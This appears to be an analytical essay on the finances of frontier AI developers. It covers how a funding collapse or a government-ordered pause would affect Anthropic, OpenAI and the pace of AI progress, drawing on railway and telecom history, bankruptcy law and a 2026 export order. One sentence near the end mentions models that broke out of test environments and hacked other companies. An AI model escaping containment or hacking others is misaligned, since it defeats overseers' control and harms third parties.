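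The trustees' powers are useful, but most of them apply only after Anthropic has built a model. The trustees can replace directors who ignore safety, but they do not decide whether to start the next training run. They also did not prevent the change to the pause commitment, even though Anthropic's rules required the board to consult them before approving it. They may have agreed that pausing alone was a bad idea.

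Ordinary shareholders have little power at Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything outside the Trust's control. But investors could still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, and neither the Trust nor the founders can use their votes to cancel a payment that Anthropic owes to a cloud company. The structure therefore protects Anthropic better against impatient shareholders than against its compute contracts.

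### Are richer developers more careful?

The AI Safety Index of December 2025, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, rates Anthropic and OpenAI above Google and Meta on safety. This suggests that dependence on investors is not the main cause of carelessness, since Anthropic and OpenAI depend on investors more than Google and Meta do.

| Developer | Main source of money at the time | Overall grade |
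|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and customers | C+ |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising profits | C |
| Meta | Advertising profits | D |
| xAI | Investors | D |

The two developers with plenty of their own cash scored below the two best-known ones without it. But this is a weak test, because it covers only five companies and the grades depend partly on how much each company publishes, which may differ from how careful it is. The companies also differ in ways unrelated to money. Anthropic's founders, for example, were unusually worried about AI safety, and the company might have scored even higher with Google's profits behind it.

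Google and Meta face competition too. If people start asking a chatbot instead of searching the web, Google could lose some of the advertising revenue it depends on. A company can therefore feel pressure to release its next model quickly even when it is in no danger of bankruptcy.

Comparing one company with itself over time may be more informative. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic was becoming far richer during those years. SaferAI made the first cut because Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones, so the score reflects the company's written policies rather than accidents. Even so, the pattern is closer to the metal mine study's finding that injuries rose when prices were high than to the idea that companies become careless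 as they run out of money.

Karnofsky, Coxon and Leike give good evidence that commercial pressure exists and of how it feels inside a company. None of them could observe the same company with more money or fewer rivals, so their accounts can't show how much of the pressure came from the need for money and how much from competition. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may eventually provide a better test. In it, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the model is safe. If Anthropic had such a lead and went ahead without that case, it could not blame its competitors, and its need for revenue would be a much more plausible explanation.

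## How far a funding collapse would slow AI

A developer that cannot raise money has to buy less compute, so it runs fewer experiments and trains fewer or smaller models. Research is also the easiest large cost to cut, because customers would notice only when the next model came late. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on developing models as on serving customers. How much AI as a whole would slow depends on how closely progress follows compute and how much research would continue elsewhere.

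### From compute to progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the AI testing group METR. An AI model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

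Compute contributes in two ways. Larger training runs produce better models, and experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, *A*. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

*A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *E* is the compute used for experiments, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If compute grows steadily, algorithms end up growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. This gives a simple rule:

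growth in time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

Here ε is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those numbers, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon nearly eight times as long. Without better algorithms, a training run ten times larger would make it less than three times as long.

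The rule also implies that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 160 working hours) requires just over seven doublings, which would take 4.3 years at seven months per doubling and 8.5 years at fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the past trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

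To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two AI model families whose training methods hardly vary from one size to another. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to what they expected, but it leveled off a little for the largest models. If that continues, AI's ability to do one-week tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two. The evidence from two families is limited, and the researchers do not call it decisive.

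They forecast slower growth in compute, not a collapse. If compute shrank, the simple rule implies that AI would get worse over time, which is absurd because researchers would not forget what they had learned. The equation for algorithms more sensibly implies that, with fewer experiments, progress would continue but more slowly.

For a rough estimate, suppose compute grows at a third of its usual rate for three years and then resumes its usual growth. AI would make one year's progress in those three years and end up two years behind. Todd (2024) reached a similar figure by judgment in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*. He thought a 50% fall in AI share prices could push back his estimate for transformative AI by a couple of years.

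### If AI does the research

Progress has sped up since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. The old trend put the one-month milestone in 2029, but at Favaro and Clark's more recent rate of a doubling about every four months, it would arrive around the end of 2027. That is before the projected slowdown in OpenAI's compute would begin. A funding collapse in 2027 might then come too late to delay this milestone much, though it could still delay harder ones.

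The faster pace may mean that compute grew faster, which would fit the model, or that AI has started to speed up research itself, in which case compute matters less than the model assumes. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips.

The paper also tests a case in which human researchers matter too. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow progress by about 45% instead of 50%. AI agents could make the research workforce grow much faster. But even if it grew tenfold a year, the same formula implies that time horizons would slightly less than double each year with flat compute. Time horizons more than tripled each year on the old trend and would grow eightfold a year at the newer pace.

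On these estimates, doubling the research workforce produces only about 0.64 of a doubling in algorithmic efficiency. A loop in which better AI does more research would therefore gradually slow. If the true figure were above one, the loop would accelerate, and a shortage of money might do little to stop it. The estimate comes from one company, so it is only weak evidence that the figure is below one. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a developer short of compute could run fewer of them.

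### Chips that keep running

A collapse would take time to affect research. A commenter on Todd's article points out that past investment has already locked in much of the growth in compute, so cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect. Some data centers would open after the crash because they were already nearly finished.

The table shows a simplified industry that has doubled its chip purchases every year and then stops buying completely. Each chip lasts five years.

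| Years after purchases stop | Chips in use | Chips if purchases had kept doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 97 | 200 |
| 2 | 90 | 400 |
| 3 | 77 | 800 |
| 4 | 52 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 0 | 3,200 |

Because most of the chips are new, three quarters still work after three years. That is plenty to keep serving customers and training models of roughly the current size, but it is less than a tenth of what the industry would have had if it had kept growing. In a real collapse, companies would still buy some chips, and newer ones would do more computing per dollar.

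Weak sales would also free up chips for research. In Amodei's example, research compute rises by 50%. This one-time gain would roughly equal seven months of growth for a developer whose compute doubles every year.

A reader of Remmelt's LessWrong post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) worried about a vicious circle in which slow progress scares investors and lower investment slows progress further. This is less likely because funding cuts take time to slow progress, and new advances may bring investors back before then. It could still happen if models disappointed people for several years in a row.

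### Railways after 1847 and telecoms after 2000

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s ended similarly, with construction continuing long after investors lost their enthusiasm. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at 7.3% of Britain's economic output (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*).

| Year | Investment | Miles of track opened that year | Total miles in service | Railway revenue |
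|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 909 | 3,945 | £8.4 million |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 1,400 | 5,345 | £9.8 million |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 687 | 6,032 | £11.4 million |
| 1851 | £9.9 million | 269 | 6,890 | £14.4 million |
| 1860 | £10.9 million | 431 | 10,433 | £26.4 million |

More railway track opened in 1848 than in the year when investment peaked. Odlyzko explains that companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for nothing. By 1851, however, investment had fallen 77% from its peak, and annual track openings had fallen 81% from 1848. If AI followed the same pattern, the first year after a crash would show little sign of the slowdown to come.

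Investors in Britain's railway boom did badly. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that an index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The East Anglian Railway had planned to build 87 miles of track for £764,400. By the end of 1848 it had built 68 miles for £1,247,382, and its revenue in 1855 was about half the original forecast. But its trains kept running, and it became part of a larger railway in 1862. Britain had a much larger rail network than before the boom, and use of the network kept growing.

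*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the American telecoms boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000. Infrastructure spending in developed countries fell from about $230 billion in 2000 to $194 billion in 2001, according to a Caslon industry profile. The American Prospect cites an estimate that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of optical fiber, only 5% of which was in use. Internet providers such as PSINet went bankrupt. PBS's *Boom and Bust* put the industry's outstanding loans at about $500 billion and its job losses at 250,000 in 2001.

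Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, has the impression that companies never used much of this spare fiber, because better fiber came on the market. In some cases they pulled the newer fiber through the empty conduits. People often assume instead that the internet later grew into the spare fiber. Odlyzko says he would like firmer data.

AI data centers resemble the fiber more than the railways, because AI chips become outdated within years, while a Victorian line could carry trains for decades. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips, like the conduits, but they are a small part of a data center's cost. A developer that bought a failed rival's data centers in 2028 would get a bargain, but by 2033 most of the remaining value would be in the buildings and power connections.

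### Developers that would carry on

Google and Meta could keep training models with their advertising profits, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's suppliers might want to keep those companies' technology going. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, expect a failing developer would probably find a buyer, but its costs and pace of development would change. A commenter on Remmelt's post suggests that Microsoft might absorb OpenAI.

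A takeover could speed up some research. If two companies were spending the same amount on similar training runs, the combined company could do one run twice as large. But a takeover could also slow research, because the combined company would have less competition and the buyer might want the customers more than the research. If the whole industry were in trouble, potential buyers would also be trying to save money. A single bankruptcy would therefore probably slow AI much less than a general loss of confidence in the industry.

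China would be better placed than the United States to keep developing AI after a funding collapse, according to Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025). Chinese developers get money from the state as well as private investors, and universities and smaller companies do research alongside the large ones. They have also favored cheap models that others can download and adapt. Chatham House thinks American developers might respond to a crash by raising prices and seeking military contracts, leaving much of the world market to China.

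The argument about China's funding doesn't depend on Chatham House's view in December 2025 that language models were reaching a plateau, which the progress of 2026 has disproved. Chinese models have since become stronger competitors. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

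Anyone with enough compute can download and run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, even if its developer goes bankrupt. Chinese developers could therefore close much of the gap if American ones stalled. Moving beyond the current frontier would be harder, because they would need more compute of their own and would have no leader to learn from.

### Cheap compute and impatient investors

Remmelt sees a crash as an opportunity to restrict AI. Developers would have less money, their executives would be distracted, and the public would be angry about the waste. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov replied that developers can cut research spending quickly, but data centers need years of use to pay for themselves. A crash would therefore hurt cloud companies most and make compute cheap.

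Remmelt agreed and found this worrying. He thought chips would last at least three years, during which researchers could rent them for little more than their running costs. With less pressure to release products, they might follow their own curiosity and invent methods that need far less compute and data. He expected them to have concluded by then that making current models larger was a dead end.

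Investors might also put more pressure on developers to release products. If they wanted profits soon, a developer might stop funding research that would make money only in the distant future. Its researchers would work on customer service tools, for instance, instead of trying to build an AI that can do research. Developers would then have less to spend on research just when compute became cheap.

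Both effects could happen, but at different organizations. Developers that still needed investors would turn to products, while universities, new companies and Google could use the cheap compute. According to a comment in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Google, Microsoft and Amazon would probably use idle chips for their own projects. This would redirect some research but not replace all the lost funding.

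AI products also overlap more with AI research than they used to. Most of the new demand in early 2026 came from AI coding tools, which AI companies use in their own research too. Investors who insisted on profits might therefore push a company to improve the systems that could automate AI research. They would be more likely to cut projects that need enormous training runs or have no obvious customers.

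Remmelt's predictions about timing have been poor. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) describes his bet of $5,000 against $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. To win, he needed at least two of three revenues to fall below a threshold: $1.6 billion a year for OpenAI, $400 million a year for Anthropic, and $8.5 billion a quarter for Nvidia's data-center business. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have been many times higher than their thresholds. His poor timing doesn't show that he is wrong about what cheap compute would do, but that argument is untested.

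### What happens to the models and the staff

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If its developer failed, a buyer could take over the whole company and continue as before, or a bankruptcy court could approve a sale of the weights, data and other assets, often free of the company's debts. If the business closed because nobody wanted to run it, its lenders would still want to sell anything valuable.

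Courts have little experience with such sales. The law firm Baker Donelson explains in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* that the first prominent AI bankruptcy of the current boom, that of Builder.ai's parent company in 2025, mostly concerned alleged fraud. The ownership of models remained largely unsettled. Weights are usually protected as trade secrets, if at all, and that protection requires the company to have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Companies in trouble have often cut security staff and spending. At a frontier developer, such cuts could weaken the claim to trade secret protection and would make it easier for criminals or foreign governments to steal the weights.

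A buyer might not get everything it needed. Many data licenses forbid the company to transfer them without permission, and privacy rules can restrict the sale of users' records. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman to protect customers' privacy and eventually approved a sale to a nonprofit connected to the founder.

American bankruptcy law has no comparable procedure for a dangerous model. The Baker Donelson article notes that the law's definition of intellectual property doesn't specifically mention AI. A court would normally try to get a good price for the creditors, and might have little reason to prefer a careful buyer to a higher bidder. A company that bought only Anthropic's weights would presumably not have to follow Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or keep the Trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

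The government could still block some buyers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. It later relaxed the restrictions. It could presumably use the same power to stop a foreign company from buying a failed developer's weights, but that would not ensure that an American buyer was careful.

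Baker Donelson also recommends that customers who depend on a model negotiate escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it to the customer if the developer becomes insolvent. This is sensible protection for a hospital that relies on a small specialized model. With a frontier model, escrow could give several customers copies of the weights just as the developer lost the ability to supervise how the model is used. Frontier developers would probably refuse such terms.

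Safety researchers could leave before any sale, especially if much of their pay was in shares that had become worthless. A comment in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggests that other AI researchers who lost their jobs might move into safety work. Someone would have to employ them, though, and Todd warns that many donors to AI safety hold AI shares, so their wealth would fall in a crash too. Google might hire the best people from both groups, but it would have more commercial reason to hire those who could improve its models.

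### Nationalizing a failed developer

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if they fail. Their research would move to national laboratories overseen by Congress. Their data centers would operate like a water or electricity utility, selling compute to the public under strict regulation. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

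Under Schneier and Sanders's plan, the government would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. It would also make models more open and stop companies from wasting resources on competing training runs. It would not rescue investors or keep paying the highest salaries. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a broader plan from the think tank New Consensus, would turn failed AI and financial companies into public utilities.

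Nationalizing an AI company would cost the government less after the company failed than before. A reader of Schneier and Sanders' *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) points out that the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Buying half of a trillion-dollar company would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but the shares of a bankrupt one would be worth almost nothing. The government would still have to pay lenders for any chips and buildings they had a claim to.

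One reader of Schneier and Sanders' essay objected that private buyers would take the useful parts without public money, and that the government already had a deficit of $1.9 trillion. Other readers did not trust the government with such powerful technology. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues from the left that companies design AI to make labor cheaper and concentrate power, and that public ownership would not change this.

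The plan's pay limits may be its biggest practical weakness. If researchers had to accept civil service salaries while Google paid far more, many would leave, and the government could own models it had trouble improving. That would slow the failed developer's work, but Google would gain its staff. Public ownership would also not guarantee a slower pace, because a government worried about China might spend more on training than investors had been willing to.

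### A collapse compared with a deliberate slowdown

A funding collapse and a deliberate slowdown could reduce the growth of compute by the same amount and still have very different effects on safety.

| | Funding collapse | Deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Starts when investors lose confidence | Can start when tests find a danger |
| Coverage | Hits developers that need outside money first | Applies to everyone the rule or agreement covers |
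| Reversibility | Ends when funding returns | Ends when the people who set the limit lift it |
| Use of the time | Safety budgets may shrink too | Researchers and governments can plan ahead |

A collapse could easily come at the wrong time. Investors might panic over interest rates while models were still fairly safe, or keep paying for training after tests had found serious dangers. Even a well-timed collapse might take two years to affect research. A law could stop a particular training run within days, if regulators recognized the danger and were willing to act.

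A collapse would also be poorly targeted for safety. It would hit OpenAI and Anthropic before Google and Meta, which got worse safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index. A national law could apply to all four, but not to Chinese developers in China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so an agreement between the two would cover most of it. The two countries would still need a way to check each other's compliance.

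A funding collapse would be less likely to end in a sudden burst of progress than a deliberate slowdown that limited only training. Chipmakers would have produced fewer chips during the collapse, so developers would need time to catch up. British railway investment was still only a quarter of its peak level in 1860, thirteen years after the peak. If a deliberate slowdown limited training but let companies keep buying chips, they could have enormous spare capacity when it ended and make several years of progress very quickly. Governments could reduce that risk by lifting the limit gradually or by restricting chips as well.

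How people would use the extra time is harder to predict. Todd expects a crash to make new rules harder to pass, because AI would seem less urgent and people who had warned about it would look alarmist. A comment in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggests instead that governments could act while technology companies were lobbying less and the public was angry with them.

Todd's worry was more justified in 2024, when most warnings were about future systems. By late 2026, members of Congress could point to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and they could still do so after a fall in share prices. But if a crash caused a recession, Congress would have jobs and banks to worry about, and might be reluctant to restrict an industry that was already shrinking. Congress could avoid that problem by passing the rules before a crash.

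## What a deliberate slowdown would do to the companies' finances

A law that slowed AI before a crash would affect developers that had already committed to paying for years of compute. Their sales would grow more slowly or stop growing, while their payments kept rising. Dario Amodei warned in February 2026 that a developer could go bankrupt if its revenue came a year late. He was describing an unplanned delay, but a developer would owe the same payments if a government had ordered the delay.

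### The same loss from two different causes

Suppose a developer takes in 100 a year, pays 80 for compute and spends 15 on everything else, leaving a surplus of 5. It expects sales of 140 next year, so it has signed contracts that raise its compute payments to 110. The table shows other possible outcomes.

| Next year | Revenue | Compute payments | Other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales grow as planned | 140 | 110 | 15 | +15 |
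| This developer pauses alone, payments stay at 80 | 70 | 80 | 15 | −25 |
| This developer pauses alone, payments rise | 70 | 110 | 15 | −55 |
| All developers pause, payments rise | 100 | 110 | 15 | −25 |
| All developers pause, suppliers defer the increase | 100 | 80 | 15 | +5 |
| All developers slow down, payments rise | 120 | 110 | 15 | −5 |

In this example, a developer that pauses alone loses 30% of its sales because customers leave for rivals with newer models. If every developer pauses, customers have no newer models to switch to, so the developer keeps its sales, but it still has to make its contract payments. If those payments rise as agreed, it loses 25 a year, as much as it would by pausing alone with level payments. With 50 in the bank, it would last two years in either case.

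If the suppliers defer the increase, the developer keeps its surplus of 5. So the same pause, with the same effect on research, can leave a company solvent or on its way to bankruptcy, depending on how the pause's designers treat the contracts. Under a milder limit, with sales growing by 20% instead of 40%, the developer would lose only 5, which it could probably borrow.

Sales might be higher than the table assumes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that large companies adopt a product like Claude Code many months later than startups because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. Those customers would keep signing up during a pause. The developer with payments of 110 would break even if its sales grew by 25%.

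A developer might find it harder to cut costs in a deliberate slowdown than in a plateau, because if it expects to start again, it will want to keep its researchers and chips.

Deferring payments also costs money, because somebody has to lend the developer the missing 30, and at 6% interest that costs 1.8 a year. Google could wait for its money, but CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers, might miss payments to its own lenders. With leased chips like Anthropic's, a deferral that the lenders had not agreed to could count as a default and trigger Broadcom's guarantee. Postponing the delivery of the chips as well would be much cheaper, but that works only if the supplier hasn't bought them yet, so a year's notice of a pause could save a lot of money.

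### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI could afford it

If Anthropic had paused alone in October 2026 and permanently lost 30% of its sales, it would be taking in about $48 billion a year. Based on the earlier estimates of its payments and other costs, its shortfall would be about $39 billion in the first year and $85 billion in each year after that. The roughly $264 billion it had available after its share sale would last until the spring of 2030. If it lost another 30% of its remaining sales every year, the money would run out in late 2029.

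OpenAI has less room to absorb a slowdown. Losing 30% of its annualized revenue would cost it about $15 billion a year, raising its expected cash burn from $45 billion to $60 billion. Its reported $130 billion would then last a little over two years instead of nearly three, not counting the large payments to Oracle that begin in 2027. It would also have to raise money during the pause, and it was already struggling to raise money without a pause.

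A one-year pause would therefore probably not bankrupt either company, but it could be very expensive for their shareholders. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. To reach that range from its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have to grow by 52% to 63% a year. If sales were flat for the first year, they would have to grow by 76% to 93% a year after that. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a pause as "a hole in the thesis" for that reason.

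The essay also argues that compute contracts make pausing harder because the suppliers are among Anthropic's largest investors. But their investments could instead make pausing easier. Google and Amazon would lose both a customer and the value of their shares if they pushed Anthropic into bankruptcy over a late payment, so they have more reason than most creditors to be patient. The lenders who financed Anthropic's leased chips have less reason to be patient because they only want their loans repaid.

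Ordinary shareholders may be less patient than Google. In an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. This is reasonable advice for investors, but it gives managers another reason not to delay a model.

### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei has since supported slowing AI development, but not pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI safer. He wanted developers to agree to limit the rate of progress, with government support for some of the coordination because it is "legally challenging". He was presumably referring to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

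Amodei thought coordinated pacing could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is plausible if that means Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI. But two companies can keep their relative positions while both run short of money, as in the table row where all developers pause and their payments rise.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Those limits would apply to Anthropic's core plan, which Mowshowitz says the prospectus describes as "closing the loop". He takes this to mean AI that improves AI, and says the prospectus warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. If so, Anthropic could hardly accept such a limit alone. If the limit applied to everyone, Anthropic would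 not risk being overtaken, but it would still own or rent compute it had ordered in the expectation of faster AI development.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms supports his claim about revenue. But a long pause might force Anthropic to miss a payment, which none of those choices did.

### The June order against two Anthropic models

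The closest thing to a real test of a forced stop began on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and it disputed that this was serious enough to justify a recall. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

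The order had no visible effect on Anthropic's revenue. Before the order, the company had forecast second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a summary of press reports. It took in $11.6 billion. But the order covered only the last 18 days of the quarter, and the two models it affected had been on sale for only three days when it came. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Even if the two models would have brought in a tenth of Anthropic's sales during those 18 days, the loss would have been about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue, which is too little for outsiders to detect in a company growing so fast.

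Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, after the models had come back. Mowshowitz lists several other explanations, including a strong competing model from OpenAI, the unpopularity of some of Anthropic's Opus models and possibly the season. He also mentions Anthropic's requirement that customers let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could catch people getting around the safeguards. Anthropic admitted that this "carries real costs for us with customers". The requirement may have cost Anthropic more than the government's order did, and it is a small example of what a developer risks when it adopts a safety measure alone.

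The order more clearly affected what people thought could go wrong. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares one forecaster's estimates at three points.

| Estimate | Before the order | During it | After it was lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue in May 2027, median | $93 billion | $93 billion | Not given |
| Chance of a share sale before May 21, 2027 | About 88% | About 78% | Not given |
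| Market value 90 days after the sale, bad case (10th percentile) | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |

The revenue forecast stayed the same largely because Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on models the order didn't cover. The forecaster thought the main risk was a delay to the share sale, since regulators would examine a prospectus more closely if the government had just switched off the company's best product. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about a month before the forecaster's median date.

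These are one person's estimates, and FutureSearch sells forecasting software. But they fit the idea that a short interruption costs little when people expect it to end. During the order, the forecaster's median date for Fable's return was July 22, but the range extended to the end of January 2027. An open-ended order would have been much more alarming. People who design a slowdown could reduce its cost by publishing the conditions for lifting it.

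The order is still poor evidence about a pause in training. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the order stopped Anthropic from selling a finished model but left it free to build the next one. The order is better evidence about the emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act draft, or about a short delay under the MONITOR Act. A long delay would cost more, because customers who made do with Opus would have paid $25 per million output tokens instead of the $50 Anthropic charged for its top models.

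### The November vote on data centers

In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of Congress and voters approved most of 41 local measures to restrict data centers. Two days later, technology shares had one of their worst days in years. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) linked the fall partly to fears that the election results would slow data-center construction. UBS analysts estimated that about 30% of the U.S. data-center capacity due to open in 2028 could be at risk.

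Shares in the companies that build and supply data centers fell furthest. Nvidia lost about 9% during the day, AMD about 15% and CoreWeave 12%, and the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. Amazon and Alphabet lost only about 2% to 2.5%. The American stock market lost roughly $3 trillion in value, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

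Yet the Dow Jones index rose 3% the day after the vote, when investors already knew who had won. It was the index's best result after a midterm election in 44 years. Investors sold shares in some companies that supply data centers with power and equipment, such as Vistra and Vertiv, while shares in several of the large technology companies that pay for the construction rose. One would expect this if investors thought the vote would hurt the suppliers more than their customers. The broader market fell only on the second day, after heavy selling in Asia and weak results from technology companies such as Qualcomm and Arm.

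Credit had also been getting scarcer for months. Interest rates rose in late summer, and Parekh reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Investors were already nervous when they began to fear construction limits, so nobody can say how much of the $3 trillion was due to the vote.

Share prices fell, but no developer is known to have lost revenue because of the vote, and Anthropic completed its record share sale two weeks later. A limit on construction may even be easier for a developer than a limit on training. If its payments start only when a data center opens, delaying construction also delays the payments, much as in the table's deferred case. Companies like CoreWeave, which borrow before they can charge rent, would bear more of the cost. But a developer that was short of compute, as Anthropic was in the third quarter, might have to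 turn customers away or keep renting at high short-term prices.

### Guarantees and the fear of a recession

A slowdown that threatened large companies would pressure the government to rescue them. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the company might need a government loan guarantee to fund its investments. She soon withdrew the idea. Storm took her remark as a hint that OpenAI had become too big to fail.

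David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that month that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards." He also said he opposed bailing out individual AI companies. Storm thinks the recession warning supported Friar's request, but the warning is compatible with opposing bailouts. If OpenAI failed and Google finished its data centers, investment could continue without a rescue. A limit on the whole industry would be harder for Sacks to accept than one bankruptcy, because no other company could take over the spending.

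Government loan guarantees could make slowing down harder. Suppose the government had guaranteed $100 billion of a developer's debt, and a pause caused a default in which lenders recovered half. The pause would cost taxpayers $50 billion, and officials would know this when they decided whether to order it. The guarantee would also make the developer's loans cheaper, which would encourage it to sign larger contracts.

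A narrower guarantee might do the opposite. The government could promise to cover only payments that suppliers defer during a government-ordered pause, under contracts signed before the law passed. Suppliers could then afford to wait, and developers would gain nothing by ordering extra compute afterward. Voters might still see the guarantee as a bailout, and it would partly be one, since the companies chose to sign the contracts.

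How much the economy depends on AI spending is less certain than Sacks's warning suggests. Storm, an academic economist, wrote in late 2025 that data centers were the main source of growth in an otherwise "sclerotic" American economy. Parekh puts the AI buildout at 3.6% of US economic output, compared with 2.2% for railroads at their peak and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms. His figures come from a newsletter chart rather than official statistics.

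AI investment's contribution to growth depends mainly on how much the investment rises, rather than on its share of output. If it rose from 2.6% to 3.6% of output in a year, it would add up to one percentage point to growth. If it then stayed at 3.6%, it would add almost nothing the following year, even with as much construction as before. A slowdown that only stopped spending from rising would therefore lower measured growth.

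If spending fell by half, the direct loss would be up to 1.8% of American output. But many of the chips come from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output. If half of the spending went on imports, the direct loss would be about 0.9%. That would be serious, but it would not necessarily cause a recession unless falling share prices and frightened lenders did further damage.

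### Whether dependence is a reason to wait

Some people will conclude from these numbers that the government shouldn't slow AI at all, because a limit would soon put jobs, pensions and tax revenue at risk to prevent a harm that might come later or never. This is a strong argument against a badly designed pause, especially one that is imposed without notice and leaves the contracts unchanged.

As a general rule, the financial argument against a slowdown would get stronger with every data center, because the more the companies spent, the more dangerous it would be to stop them, even if tests had found that the next model was unsafe. Refusing to slow down also doesn't guarantee that the investment continues. New AI debt fell by 80% between June and September 2026, before the midterm vote and without any national limit on AI development.

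The alternative is to slow down early, before the commitments grow. In the invented example, a developer that learns about the limit before it signs for the increase still pays 80 and keeps its surplus. Waiting can be expensive, because commitments can grow as quickly as Anthropic's did in 2026. Some analysts cited by Gioino similarly thought that resistance to data centers could deflate an AI bubble without popping it.

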